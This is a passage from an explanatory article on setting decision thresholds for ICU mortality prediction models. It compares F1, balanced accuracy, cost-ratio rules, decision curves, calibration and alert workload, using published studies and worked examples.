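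They also show that flagging everyone maximises F1 when a model gives every patient the same risk. In the running example, flagging everyone gives an F1 of 0.188, higher than any of the three boosting models at a threshold of 0.50.

### A better model makes a missed death count for less

In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) compared models that predict ICU mortality on real patient data from MIMIC-IV, including a language model that reads each patient's record as text. For each model, they found the threshold with the highest F1 on one set of patients and applied it unchanged to another.

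The results also include the calibration slope for several models. The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low.

| Model | Threshold chosen by F1 | F1 on test patients | Half of that F1 | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.245 | 0.451 | 0.226 | 0.90 |
| XGBoost | 0.180 | 0.362 | 0.181 | 1.12 |
| Transformer using medical codes | 0.156 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.66 |
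| CLMBR-T, pretrained on 2.57 million patients | 0.097 | 0.426 | 0.213 | 0.49 |

The rule works well for the two models with slopes closest to 1. For the other two, the chosen threshold is well below half of F1, as expected when a model underestimates risks in that range. A version of CLMBR-T with less training on the task reached its best F1 at a threshold of 0.722, but half of that F1 was only 0.161, so its predicted risks were probably far too high.

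The language model clearly outperformed XGBoost, flagging 485 of every 1,000 deaths with about 660 false alarms, compared with 399 and about 810 for XGBoost. But its higher F1 also implies that a missed death is only as bad as 3.4 false alarms, down from 4.5 for XGBoost. If both models correctly gave a patient a risk of 0.20, XGBoost would flag the patient and the language model would not, although missing the death would be equally harmful in both cases.

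The weight F1 implies for a missed death can vary even more between groups of patients. A model with 60% recall and 80% specificity has an F1 of 0.52 among patients with cardiac arrest, 22.1% of whom die in the eICU data. With the same recall and specificity, its F1 is 0.04 among patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, 0.7% of whom die. If no other threshold gave a higher F1 in either group, a missed death would count as much as about 3 false alarms in the first group and about 49 in the second.

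### F-beta, balanced accuracy and the Youden index

Researchers who want recall to count for more can use the F-beta score:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

β is meant to express how many times as important recall is as precision. It is 1 for F1 and 2 for the common F2 score. By the same argument as before, the threshold that maximizes F-beta is the highest achievable F-beta score divided by 1 + β², so for F2 it is one-fifth of the highest achievable F2 score.

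Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, and the Youden index is their sum minus 1. The two rise and fall together, so the same threshold maximizes both. The table gives each measure for XGBoost in the running example. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with death as the positive outcome and one with survival.

| Threshold | Accuracy | F1 | Macro-F1 | F2 | Balanced accuracy | Youden index |
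|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.897 | 0.154 | 0.550 | 0.109 | 0.540 | 0.081 |
| 0.20 | 0.851 | 0.376 | 0.646 | 0.409 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.10 | 0.727 | 0.355 | 0.591 | 0.513 | 0.728 | 0.455 |
| 0 (flag everyone) | 0.103 | 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0 |

Among these thresholds, accuracy is highest at 0.50, F1 and macro-F1 at 0.20, and F2, balanced accuracy and the Youden index at 0.10. A researcher could therefore justify any of the three published thresholds by choosing a measure that is highest there.

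The best F2 of 0.513 implies a threshold of 0.103 and a cost ratio of about 8.7, far more than the "twice as important" that a β of 2 suggests. As with F1, the ratio changes with the model. If a better model reached an F2 of 0.70, a missed death would count as much as about 6 false alarms.

Balanced accuracy weighs deaths caught against false alarms at a ratio that doesn't depend on the model. In the running example, each extra death flagged adds 1/1,068 to recall, and each extra false alarm subtracts 1/9,252 from specificity. Flagging one more death therefore offsets 9,252/1,068, or 8.7, false alarms, the same ratio that "balanced" class weights gave the logistic regression. Flagging a patient with risk *s* raises expected balanced accuracy only if *s* is above the prevalence, 1,068/10,320.

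Balanced accuracy agrees with F2 here only by coincidence. It always weights a missed death relative to a false alarm by the ratio of survivors to deaths, so the weight depends on the death rate. It would be about 90 for the cardiac surgery patients of Kao and colleagues, of whom 1.1% died, and about 3.5 for patients after cardiac arrest. A death after heart surgery may be easier to prevent, but the death rate alone can't show that.

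Van Calster and colleagues object to setting a threshold by the Youden index for a similar reason. The index treats recall and specificity as equally important, which they say is almost never right in medicine.

### Two studies that relied on F1

Nguyen and Mittal (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, used F1 to set a threshold for ICU patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They trained XGBoost on 20,058 patients from MIMIC-IV, 8.9% of whom died in the ICU. Recall was very low at the default threshold of 0.50. They then tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 and chose one of about 0.17 to 0.18, which gave the highest F1. They describe this method as a pragmatic way to balance recall and precision.

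When applied to 11,475 earlier patients from the same hospital, in the older MIMIC-III database, the threshold gave a precision of 0.23, recall of 0.48, F1 of 0.31 and balanced accuracy of 0.65. For every 100 patients who died, the model flagged 48, missed 52 and raised about 160 false alarms.

Using a threshold of 0.18 means counting a missed death as 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm, if the predicted risks are calibrated. Nguyen and Mittal found that the model underestimated lower risks in the older data, so the true ratio there was probably smaller. They don't say what action a flag should lead to, so it is impossible to judge whether missing 52 deaths in 100 is acceptable. If a flag only meant an extra examination, a lower threshold would probably be better.

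The study also shows how F1 can mislead in a comparison of models. Nguyen and Mittal tuned the threshold only for XGBoost and left the other models at 0.50. The random forest had an F1 of zero because it flagged almost nobody, although it ranked patients better than chance (AUC-ROC 0.699). Another boosting method had an F1 of 0.28 without tuning, against 0.31 for XGBoost, and the two had almost identical AUC-ROCs.

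In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026) recommend macro-F1 because it gives both outcomes equal weight, however rare one is. They studied 17,018 patients admitted to Brazilian hospitals with COVID-19, not only those in ICUs. One XGBoost model predicted death in hospital, which happened to 18% of patients, and another predicted the need for dialysis.

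Lowering the mortality model's cutoff from 50% to 10% increased the number of deaths flagged from 202 to 261 and false alarms from 88 to 188. Based on the published recall, missed deaths fell from about 80 to about 22. There were 1.7 extra false alarms for each extra death flagged, which most hospitals would accept if a flag led to closer monitoring. Yet macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.830 to 0.827, because the F1 for survival fell from 0.939 to 0.921 while the F1 for death rose from 0.721 to 0.732.

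In the dialysis model, macro-F1 was 0.731 at both the 30% and the 10% cutoff. Lowering the cutoff raised recall from 56% to 84% and reduced precision from 48% to 40%. Macro-F1 alone would not show that the lower cutoff correctly identified 50% more patients.

Ventura and colleagues are right that AUC-ROC doesn't reveal such differences, and they also report recall and precision at every cutoff. They say that no single measure is enough and that the right balance depends on the setting. Their results strongly support following that advice and not using macro-F1 to choose the cutoff.

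### Proper measures

Van Calster and colleagues also object that F1 is an improper measure. They call a measure proper if, on average, no model can score better than one that gives every patient the correct probability. With an improper measure, a model can improve its score by giving wrong probabilities.

F1 at a fixed threshold is improper, meaning that a model can score higher by reporting less accurate risks. In the running example, if all of XGBoost's predicted risks were halved, a threshold of 0.10 would flag exactly the patients whom 0.20 flagged before. F1 at 0.10 would rise from 0.355 to 0.376, although the model would now predict about half as many deaths as occurred and recall would fall from 73% to 43%.

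Van Calster and colleagues tested this in a simulation of 2,000 data sets with 1,000 people each, in which they knew everyone's true probability. About 30% of people had the outcome, and the threshold was 0.10. The true probabilities had an average F1 of 0.500. Five of the ten distorted versions scored higher. The best, which pushed probabilities below the prevalence towards zero and all the others towards one, reached 0.563.

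The same thing happened with real patients and ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. In the validation data, 23% more women had malignant tumours than the model predicted. Correcting the probabilities lowered F1 at a threshold of 0.10 from 0.818 to 0.756 and balanced accuracy from 0.799 to 0.700. Recall rose from 95% to 98%, and net benefit, which weights false alarms by the odds of the threshold, stayed almost the same.

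Some measures are proper at one particular threshold, the one that maximises them. This is 0.50 for accuracy and the prevalence for balanced accuracy and the Youden index. Van Calster and colleagues also list F1 as proper at the prevalence, but by the result of Lipton and colleagues, this is true only when the best F1 is twice the prevalence. That was nearly the case in the simulation, where half the best F1 of 0.563 is 0.28 and the prevalence was 0.30. The condition fails in the running example, where half the best F1 is 0.19 and the prevalence is 0.10.

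The second criterion in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* is that a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh errors by their medical consequences. The paper classes F1, like AUPRC, as a mixture of the two because it leaves out survivors who were correctly not flagged. Of the 32 measures, 17 met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

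This tally exaggerates the difference between F1 and similar measures. Balanced accuracy passes the second criterion, but anyone who uses it to choose a threshold also accepts a cost ratio without a medical reason. Neither F1 nor balanced accuracy should determine which patients a hospital flags.

### When F1 is still useful

F1 is most defensible for quickly comparing models before anyone has decided how to use them. There is no cost ratio to apply yet, and AUC-ROC may hide differences among the patients with the highest risks. Sumpter gives an example with 11,183 regions of mammograms, 2.3% of which contained tiny calcium deposits. Logistic regression and a boosting model both had an AUC-ROC of 0.92 on the test half, but their best F1 scores were 0.60 and 0.69. The size of that difference is uncertain because the test half had only 130 positive regions.

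A comparison like this is fair only if each model uses its own best threshold, chosen on separate data, as in the study by Gupta, Delaney and Russo. The maximum F1 then depends only on how a model ranks patients, so distorting the probabilities cannot improve it, which avoids most of the objection that F1 is not a proper scoring rule. With one fixed threshold for every model, F1 can rank the models badly wrong. At a threshold of 0.50 in the running example, F1 was highest for logistic regression (0.298) and the random forest (0.213), the two models with the lowest AUC-ROC.

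Sumpter also tries to explain in words why the F1 threshold often works well. F1 is highest at approximately the threshold that maximises the chance that one randomly chosen patient who died was flagged and one randomly chosen flagged patient died. This chance is recall multiplied by precision. The approximation is good when precision and recall are similar at the best threshold, but it is looser for XGBoost in the running example. There the chance is 17% at a threshold of 0.10 and 14% at 0.20, whereas F1 is higher at 0.20.

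Sumpter proposes replacing F1 with a measure that is easier to explain, the precision at the threshold where a random flagged patient and a random patient who died are equally likely to have the higher predicted risk. In the mammogram data, this precision was 35% for logistic regression and 49% for the boosting model. Clinicians would find those figures easier to interpret than an F1 score. But the threshold still comes from the model's scores, so a hospital would have no more reason to use it for flagging patients than to use the threshold that maximises F1.

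## How should the decision threshold be set?

A hospital should first decide how many false alarms it considers as bad as one missed death. If that number is *r* and the model's predicted risks are accurate, a threshold of 1/(1 + *r*) results in the least overall harm. The threshold is 0.20 when *r* is 4 and 0.10 when *r* is 9. The default of 0.50 is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

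### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Call the cost of a missed death C_FN and the cost of a false alarm C_FP. If staff don't flag a patient whose risk of death is *s*, the expected cost is *s* × C_FN. If they do flag the patient, it is (1 − *s*) × C_FP. Flagging therefore does less harm when

*s* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a missed death is than a false alarm, so nobody has to assign a value to a death by itself. If 100 patients each have a risk of 0.20, flagging them all avoids 20 missed deaths and causes 80 false alarms on average. These balance if a missed death is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold at that ratio is 0.20.

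In medicine the rule goes back to Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who doesn't. B/H is the cost ratio. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out two thresholds for a doctor who can also order a test. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats at once above the upper one. A bedside review in an ICU works much like a test, so a hospital could use one threshold for a review and a higher one for calling a senior doctor immediately.

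Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the same rule for machine learning. Standard algorithms aim to maximize accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.50. But it can be rational to act on the less likely outcome, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the threshold to the predicted probabilities, instead of rebalancing the training set to make 0.50 the right threshold.

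He also warns that all costs must be measured from the same starting point. His example is a published data set on bank loans that assigns different costs to refusing an applicant depending on whether the applicant would have repaid, although the bank's cash position is the same either way. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it counted the staff time spent reviewing patients who survive but not the time spent reviewing patients who die.

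### The rule in the running example

The table applies three cost ratios to the XGBoost model of Karim and colleagues. The total cost is the number of missed deaths multiplied by the ratio, plus the number of false alarms.

| Threshold | Deaths missed | False alarms | Cost at 1:1 | Cost at 4:1 | Cost at 9:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 1,068 | 0 | 1,068 | 4,272 | 9,612 |
| 0.50 | 971 | 91 | 1,062 | 3,975 | 8,830 |
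| 0.20 | 604 | 935 | 1,539 | 3,351 | 6,371 |
| 0.10 | 290 | 2,530 | 2,820 | 3,690 | 5,140 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 9,252 | 9,252 | 9,252 | 9,252 |

In each column, the cost is lowest at the threshold the formula gives. With only three published thresholds, the table can't show whether 0.18 would do slightly better than 0.20 at a ratio of 4.

A small error in the threshold does little harm, because flagging and not flagging are almost equally good for patients near the right threshold. If a hospital considers a missed death 4 times as bad as a false alarm, using a threshold of 0.10 instead of 0.20 would increase the total weighted harm from its errors by 10%. If it considers a missed death 9 times as bad, leaving the software at 0.50 would increase that total by 72%. If it considers the two errors equally bad, the model barely beats flagging nobody even at its best threshold, so the hospital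 would have little reason to install it.

### What a missed death costs

C_FN is the harm done by failing to flag the patient. That is less than the full harm of the death, because many patients would die even if staff flagged them. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, deal with this by also giving a cost to correctly flagged patients, C_TP. If a correctly unflagged patient costs nothing, the threshold becomes

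C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP)

In a worked example for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, harm is the percentage of women who die or suffer severe complications. This is estimated at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one and 5% for unnecessary surgery on a benign tumour. Detecting a cancer therefore reduces harm by 80 percentage points, 16 times the harm of an unnecessary operation, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

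The same calculation for an ICU can give a ratio of only 9, even when a death is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose a flag leads to a treatment that prevents one in ten deaths but kills one in every 100 patients who receive it. If a death counts as 100 units of harm, a false alarm counts as 1. Flagging a patient who would otherwise have died leaves an expected harm of 91, made up of 90 for the deaths the treatment fails to prevent and 1 for the deaths it causes. Flagging that patient therefore reduces expected harm by 9, so the ratio is 9 and the threshold is 0.10.

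A more effective treatment lowers the threshold. If it prevented one death in five, the ratio would be 19 and the threshold 0.05. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the same two thresholds for a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients.

One way to set the threshold is to divide the harm of the treatment by the share of deaths or heart attacks it prevents. Djulbegovic and colleagues recommend this version when the predicted event is the outcome that treatment should prevent, as with ICU deaths. They argue that the classic formula can then count the outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the harms being weighed. Their version can also include a patient's own values, so if a patient considers the harm of the treatment twice as bad as assumed,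 the threshold doubles.

The formula needs the patient's risk without the treatment, but a model trained on hospital records predicts the risk under whatever treatment past patients received. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that ICU patients in MIMIC with a blood sodium level above 155 had a lower risk of death than patients at 145, although the higher level is more dangerous. The paper attributes this to more aggressive fluid replacement in the severe cases. A model trained on these records will predict a low risk for the severe cases, and a hospital that withheld treatment because of that prediction would remove the care that had made the risk low.

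### Net benefit and decision curves

Total costs grow with the number of patients, so researchers usually report net benefit per patient. Vickers and Elkin proposed it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) as a way to include clinical consequences using only the data set on which a model is tested. For a threshold *t* and *n* patients,

net benefit = deaths flagged / *n* − (false alarms / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

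At a threshold of 0.10, *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/9, so nine false alarms offset one flagged patient who died. Among 10,320 patients, XGBoost flagged 778 who died and raised 2,530 false alarms, for a net benefit of (778 − 2,530/9)/10,320, or about 0.048. Flagging everyone gives (1,068 − 9,252/9)/10,320, or about 0.004, and flagging nobody gives zero at any threshold.

A net benefit of 0.048 is equivalent to flagging 48 dying patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. Compared with flagging everyone, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 false alarms per 100 patients without missing any deaths.

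A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually next to curves for flagging every patient and for flagging none. The figures below come from Karim and colleagues or are calculated from their published counts.

| Threshold | XGBoost | CatBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.20 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.106 | −0.121 |
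| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.006 | −0.214 | −0.793 |

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains that a model is better than flagging nobody if its precision, the death rate among flagged patients, is higher than the threshold. It is better than flagging everyone if the death rate among unflagged patients is lower than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, XGBoost was narrowly better than flagging nobody, with a precision of 51.6%, while the random forest was worse, with 42.1%. At 0.10, XGBoost easily met both conditions, with death rates of 23.5% among flagged patients and 4% among the rest.

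Researchers disagree about whether decision curves need confidence intervals. Vickers and colleagues think they seldom matter, because someone choosing between two bus routes should take the one that is faster on average even if the difference is not statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty. The bus argument holds when both options are already available, but a hospital without a model has to pay for one. XGBoost's advantage at a threshold of 0.50 is six patients out of 188 flagged, which another sample could easily reverse.

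Decision curves are most useful while people still disagree about how many false positives one true positive is worth. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for sensible upper and lower limits on that number. For ADNEX, an ovarian cancer model, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries settled on thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting at most 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations per detected cancer. If a model does better than both flagging everyone and flagging no one throughout the range, people don't need to settle their disagreement to decide whether to use it. The hospital still has to choose one threshold before the software can flag anyone.

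### A decision curve for palliative care

Allyn, Ferdynus and colleagues (2016) drew a decision curve for SAPS II in *Simplified Acute Physiology Score II as Predictor of Mortality*, using data from 4,370 patients in a French ICU, 1,018 of whom died there. The net benefit was positive at every threshold they considered, and above 0.1 for thresholds below 0.3. They concluded that the score could help considerably with end-of-life decisions, especially at thresholds under 0.5, but could never replace human judgement.

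In this study, acting on a flag meant placing the patient in palliative care. A score of 50 corresponded to a predicted risk of 15.6% and an apparently excellent net benefit of 0.142. Based on the published recall and specificity, scores above 50 flagged about 847 patients who died and about 1,177 who survived. Using a threshold of 15.6% implies that placing 5.4 survivors in palliative care is no worse than failing to provide it to one dying patient.

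That ratio is defensible if palliative care means pain relief and a conversation while treatment continues. If it means stopping the ventilator, most of the flagged patients would have lived with continued treatment, and Allyn and colleagues call the result of such an error an avoidable death. The curve is the same in both cases, and it is most favourable at low thresholds, which are the hardest to defend if flagged patients lose life support.

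Suppose that ending treatment for one patient who would have survived is as bad as continuing it for 99 who will die, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.99. Even a cut-off of 100 points, which flagged about 107 patients who died and 10 who survived, would have a net benefit of about −0.2, so doctors would do far better not to use the score to decide when to end treatment.

The study's table of diagnostic performance appears to have two columns swapped. It gives a positive predictive value of 92.7% for scores above 50, but the recall and specificity in the same row imply 41.8%. A doctor who relied on the table would expect more than nine in ten of those patients to die.

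### Why the rule needs calibrated risks

The formula compares the threshold with the patient's true risk, but the software can compare it only with the predicted risk. Suppose a faulty version of XGBoost predicted double each patient's true risk, up to a maximum of 1. A hospital with a cost ratio of 4 would set the threshold at 0.20 but flag everyone with a true risk of 0.10 or more. False alarms would rise from 935 to 2,530, and net benefit would fall from 0.022 to 0.014.

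Standard measures could make the fault look like an improvement. The AUC-ROC would hardly change, while recall at a threshold of 0.20 would rise from 43% to 73%.

The logistic regression in the last table had this problem. Balanced class weights had inflated its predicted risks, so it flagged nearly everyone at thresholds of 0.10 and 0.20. At a cost ratio of 9, a threshold of 0.50 suits the inflated risks better and raises the model's net benefit from 0.004 to 0.036. Most of the gap between it and XGBoost at that ratio therefore came from wrong probabilities and could be fixed without new patient data.

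Calibration errors have affected widely used scores. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a comparison of two heart disease risk models in 2 million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUC-ROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. The NICE version of the Framingham score had a slightly higher AUC-ROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while Framingham would select 206.

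A 2026 study of 53,866 ICU admissions in MIMIC-IV, *Calibrated and Interpretable Machine Learning for ICU Mortality Prediction*, set aside 8% of its data for recalibration. Recalibration cut the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.078 for XGBoost and from 0.151 to 0.076 for LightGBM. Since 10.7% of the patients died, giving every patient the average risk would have scored about 0.096. Both models scored worse than that before recalibration, even though they ranked patients well, with AUC-ROCs of about 0.855. After recalibration, the study found a net benefit at all thresholds from 5% to 20%.

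Mishra, McClelland and colleagues argue in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that miscalibration can take away much of a model's value even when the model still does better than flagging everyone or nobody. They therefore consider it too narrow to call miscalibration harmful only when it makes a model worse than those policies, as some researchers do. For example, the model with doubled risks has a net benefit of 0.014 at a threshold of 0.20. This is better than the zero from flagging nobody, but recalibration would raise it by more than half.

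A model can also lose its calibration when it is used at another hospital. Elkan gives a formula for correcting probabilities when the outcome is more or less common, provided that the patients who die are otherwise similar in both places, as are those who survive. If a hospital with a 5% death rate used Karim and colleagues' model, a predicted risk of 0.10 would correspond to a true risk of about 0.05. To flag patients at a true risk of 0.10, the hospital would have to correct the predictions or use a threshold of about 0.20 on the uncorrected ones.

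*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) warns against recalibrating before asking why predictions and outcomes disagree. If staff respond to the alarms and save some of the flagged patients, fewer patients will die than the model predicted. Recalibration would then lower the predicted risks and silence the alarms that were working.

### Other ways of choosing a threshold

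Hospitals and researchers often choose thresholds without discussing how bad a missed death is compared with a false alarm, but every threshold on a calibrated model implies a ratio between the two harms. The table gives these ratios for the running example. The row for 90% recall is an estimate from a smooth curve fitted to the published results.

| Method | Threshold | False alarms equal to one missed death |
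|---|---|---|
| Software default | 0.50 | 1 |
| Highest F1 score | about 0.19 | 4.3 |
| Flag the 1,400 highest risks (14%) | about 0.20 | 4 |
| Highest Youden index | about 0.10 | 8.7 |
| Recall of at least 90% | about 0.05 | nearly 20 |

#### Cutoffs calculated from the data

Wynants and colleagues object to any cutoff that comes only from a statistical criterion, such as the Youden index or the number of correct classifications. Such a criterion contains a hidden judgement about the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms, and another sample from the same population would give a different cutoff. In their ADNEX data, a threshold of 31% misclassified the fewest women, and the model found 88% of the cancers with a specificity of 85%. At 6%, the threshold they based on the relative harm of the two errors, it found 98% with a specificity of 61%.

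If the predicted risks had been perfectly calibrated, the data-driven cutoff would have been 50%. The 31% cutoff therefore also reflects some miscalibration or chance variation, so there is even less reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

#### A recall floor

Van Calster and colleagues reject choosing a threshold to meet a minimum recall, such as finding at least 90% of the patients who will die, because the same minimum can require very different thresholds, depending on specificity and prevalence. They also see no basis for the rule in decision theory.

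A 90% recall floor implies very different trade-offs for ADNEX and the ICU model. ADNEX reaches 90% recall at a threshold between 20% and 31%, which implies that a missed cancer is only two to four times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Wynants and colleagues estimated 16 times, so the floor is too lax for ADNEX. The ICU model, XGBoost, would reach 90% recall at a threshold of about 0.05, with false alarms for roughly 4,700 patients, or about half of all survivors. Compared with a threshold of 0.10, it would flag about 183 more deaths, with roughly 12 extra false alarms for each, rising to nearly 20 as the threshold approaches 0.05. That might be acceptable if an alarm leads to a quick check of the chart, but excessive if it leads to a full examination.

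A recall floor also sets no limit on false alarms, so a poor model can still meet it. The worse a model ranks patients, the more false alarms it raises to reach 90% recall.

#### A fixed number of alerts

If staff can assess only a certain number of patients, the simplest policy is to flag the patients with the highest predicted risks, up to that number. This uses the available time well, and miscalibration does not affect which patients are flagged as long as the ranking stays the same. But the effective threshold then depends on which patients are in the unit. A patient with a risk of 0.25 may get no review when many others are at higher risk, while staff may review someone at 0.05 on a quiet day.

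Wynants and colleagues point out that false positives do more harm where waiting lists are long, because they delay care for patients who need it. A limit on reviews can therefore be consistent with the cost rule. In the running example, a unit that could assess 1,400 patients instead of 3,300 would be treating a missed death as equivalent to about 4 false alarms instead of 9. If its staff believe 9 is right, the unit has a reason to hire more people.

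#### A round number

Medicine already uses many round-number cut-offs for single measurements, and Lengerich and colleagues looked for signs of them in ICU records. The APACHE II and SOFA scores both use a cut-off of 3.5 for creatinine, a blood marker of poor kidney function. In MIMIC-IV, the risk of death peaked at about that level and fell at higher levels, where machines that replace kidney function were used more. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients just below the cut-off might benefit from the treatment given to those above it. The evidence is indirect, and people on long-term dialysis, who can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, might produce a similar pattern.

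Rounding a mortality model's decision threshold does little harm. Nobody can estimate the relative harm of missed deaths and false alarms precisely enough to distinguish a threshold of 0.10 from one of 0.11, and the few patients whose predicted risks fall between the two have little to gain or lose. The harm comes from adopting a round number chosen for another purpose, most commonly 0.50. Official thresholds also change. Wynants and colleagues note that American heart guidelines lowered the accepted thresholds for preventive treatment in 2013 and that a later guideline from another body raised them.

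### When staff cannot agree on a cost ratio

Few hospitals could state their cost ratio. Wynants and colleagues concede that reliable data on costs and benefits are rarely available and may not apply at another time or place, and that doctors' judgements tend to differ from those of patients. A committee may find it easier to agree that it wants to catch most deaths and can manage 20 reviews a day than to decide how many false alarms equal one missed death.

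Vickers and colleagues would say that someone has to judge what risk is high enough to act on, because otherwise a model that gives a patient a risk of 40% can't guide the decision. They suggest that a doctor start from risks of 98%, where nearly everyone would act, and 2%, where nobody would, and move inward from each until unsure. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%.

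The limit of ten applies to patients at the threshold, but it is easy to mistake for an average over all flagged patients. At a threshold of 0.10, staff in the running example would accept nine false alarms per death among patients right at the threshold, but the average over all flagged patients is only 3.3. If a committee limited the average to nine, flagging every patient would satisfy it, because there are 8.7 survivors for each death.

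A hospital can still start from a recall floor or a limit on reviews if it works out the implied cost ratio and asks whether staff can defend it. In the running example, a 90% floor means asking nurses and doctors whether they would do nearly 20 fruitless reviews to find one more dying patient. If they would not, the floor is too high. If a limit on reviews implies a ratio of 2 and staff find that unacceptably low, they have too little time for reviews.

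A hospital can also check its ratio against its current practice. Any ratio above 8.7 puts the threshold below the death rate of 10.35%. At such a ratio, a hospital with no model should give every patient the extra review, because the average patient's risk is above the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues observe that sensible thresholds often lie below the prevalence when the usual policy is to intervene, and above it when the usual policy is not to. If a hospital says its ratio is 20 but does not give everyone the extra review, either the ratio is too high or the hospital lacks the staff to act on it.

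## How many false alarms can staff act on?

Staff can act on only as many false alarms as they have time to check, and there is no agreed limit for ICU mortality models. The best field evidence comes from alerts for sepsis and clinical deterioration (usually an unplanned transfer to the ICU or a death on the ward), and most of it concerns patients outside the ICU.

The workload calculation also applies to ICU mortality models, and ICU staff also tend to stop reacting to alarms that are usually false. The benefits of alerts may not carry over, because ICU patients are already closely monitored, whereas an alert on a ward can get a patient into the ICU or bring a specialist team to the bedside. Precision also differs, because death in the ICU is more common than deterioration on a ward.

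### From a threshold to a day's work

A hospital can estimate its number of alerts from three quantities:

alerts per day = patients × scores per patient per day × share of scores at or above the threshold

Multiplying the total number of alerts by precision gives the number of true alerts. Muting further alerts about a patient for some time after the first lowers the total.

Karim and colleagues' XGBoost model scores each patient once, after 24 hours in the ICU, so a patient can trigger at most one alert. The table applies the model's results to a unit where five patients a day reach 24 hours.

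| Threshold | Flags per week | Deaths flagged | False alarms | Deaths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.20 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 11.2 | 2.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Even at 0.10, staff would review fewer than two patients a day, which many units could probably manage.

The workload grows quickly when a model scores each patient many times a day. Some sepsis models calculate a new score every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. In a 20-bed unit that makes 1,920 scores a day, and if 2% of them reached the threshold, the software would raise about 38 alerts. Hourly scoring at the same rate would raise about 10. Many of the extra alerts would concern the same few patients, because a patient's risk rarely changes much in 15 minutes.

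More frequent scoring can also lower precision. *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* compared a score that updates every minute with one that nurses calculate at intervals. The continuous score detected deteriorating patients about as often and could potentially detect them earlier, but its precision was significantly lower.

### How Kaiser Permanente chose a threshold

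Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor estimates the risk that a ward patient will deteriorate in the next 12 hours. The health system first tried it at two California hospitals, in South San Francisco and Sacramento. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes how staff prepared for it. One working group was responsible for setting the threshold and estimating its effect on clinicians' workload.

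Before the launch, the hospitals agreed on a threshold of 8%. At that threshold, recall was about 25% and specificity about 98%, and staff had to assess 10 to 12 patients to find one true case, a workload clinicians considered acceptable. If a threshold is set by weighing the harm of missed cases against that of false alarms, 8% implies that a missed case is as bad as 11.5 false alarms.

The hospitals could tolerate alerts that missed three cases in four because the alerts supplemented the usual ways of calling for help. A nurse worried about a patient with a low score could still call the rapid response team, which goes to patients who are getting worse.

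*Piloting Electronic Medical Record–Based Early Detection of Inpatient Deterioration in Community Hospitals* (Escobar, Turk and colleagues, 2016) describes an early detection system that scored 26,386 patients over two years. It raised 3,881 alerts about 1,413 of them, or 2.7 alerts for each flagged patient. That was about two alerts a day in South San Francisco and four in Sacramento. The software scored patients only every six hours, partly to prevent alert fatigue, in which staff who receive too many alerts stop responding to them.

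Each alert took a good deal of work. A rapid response nurse remeasured the patient's vital signs, assessed the patient and informed the doctor, who then reviewed the records, examined the patient and documented the response. Doctors found the original checklist redundant and annoying when they already knew the patient, and the team went through more than 30 versions before settling on a short note. A hospital that counts only time at the bedside will therefore underestimate the work a false alarm creates.

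#### Why another paper reports a recall of 49%

*Development and validation of an electronic medical record-based alert score* reports a recall of 49% for the same system, at a threshold that produces one alert a day for every 35 patients. At that alert rate, two competing scores, eCART and NEWS, had recalls of 44% and 40%.

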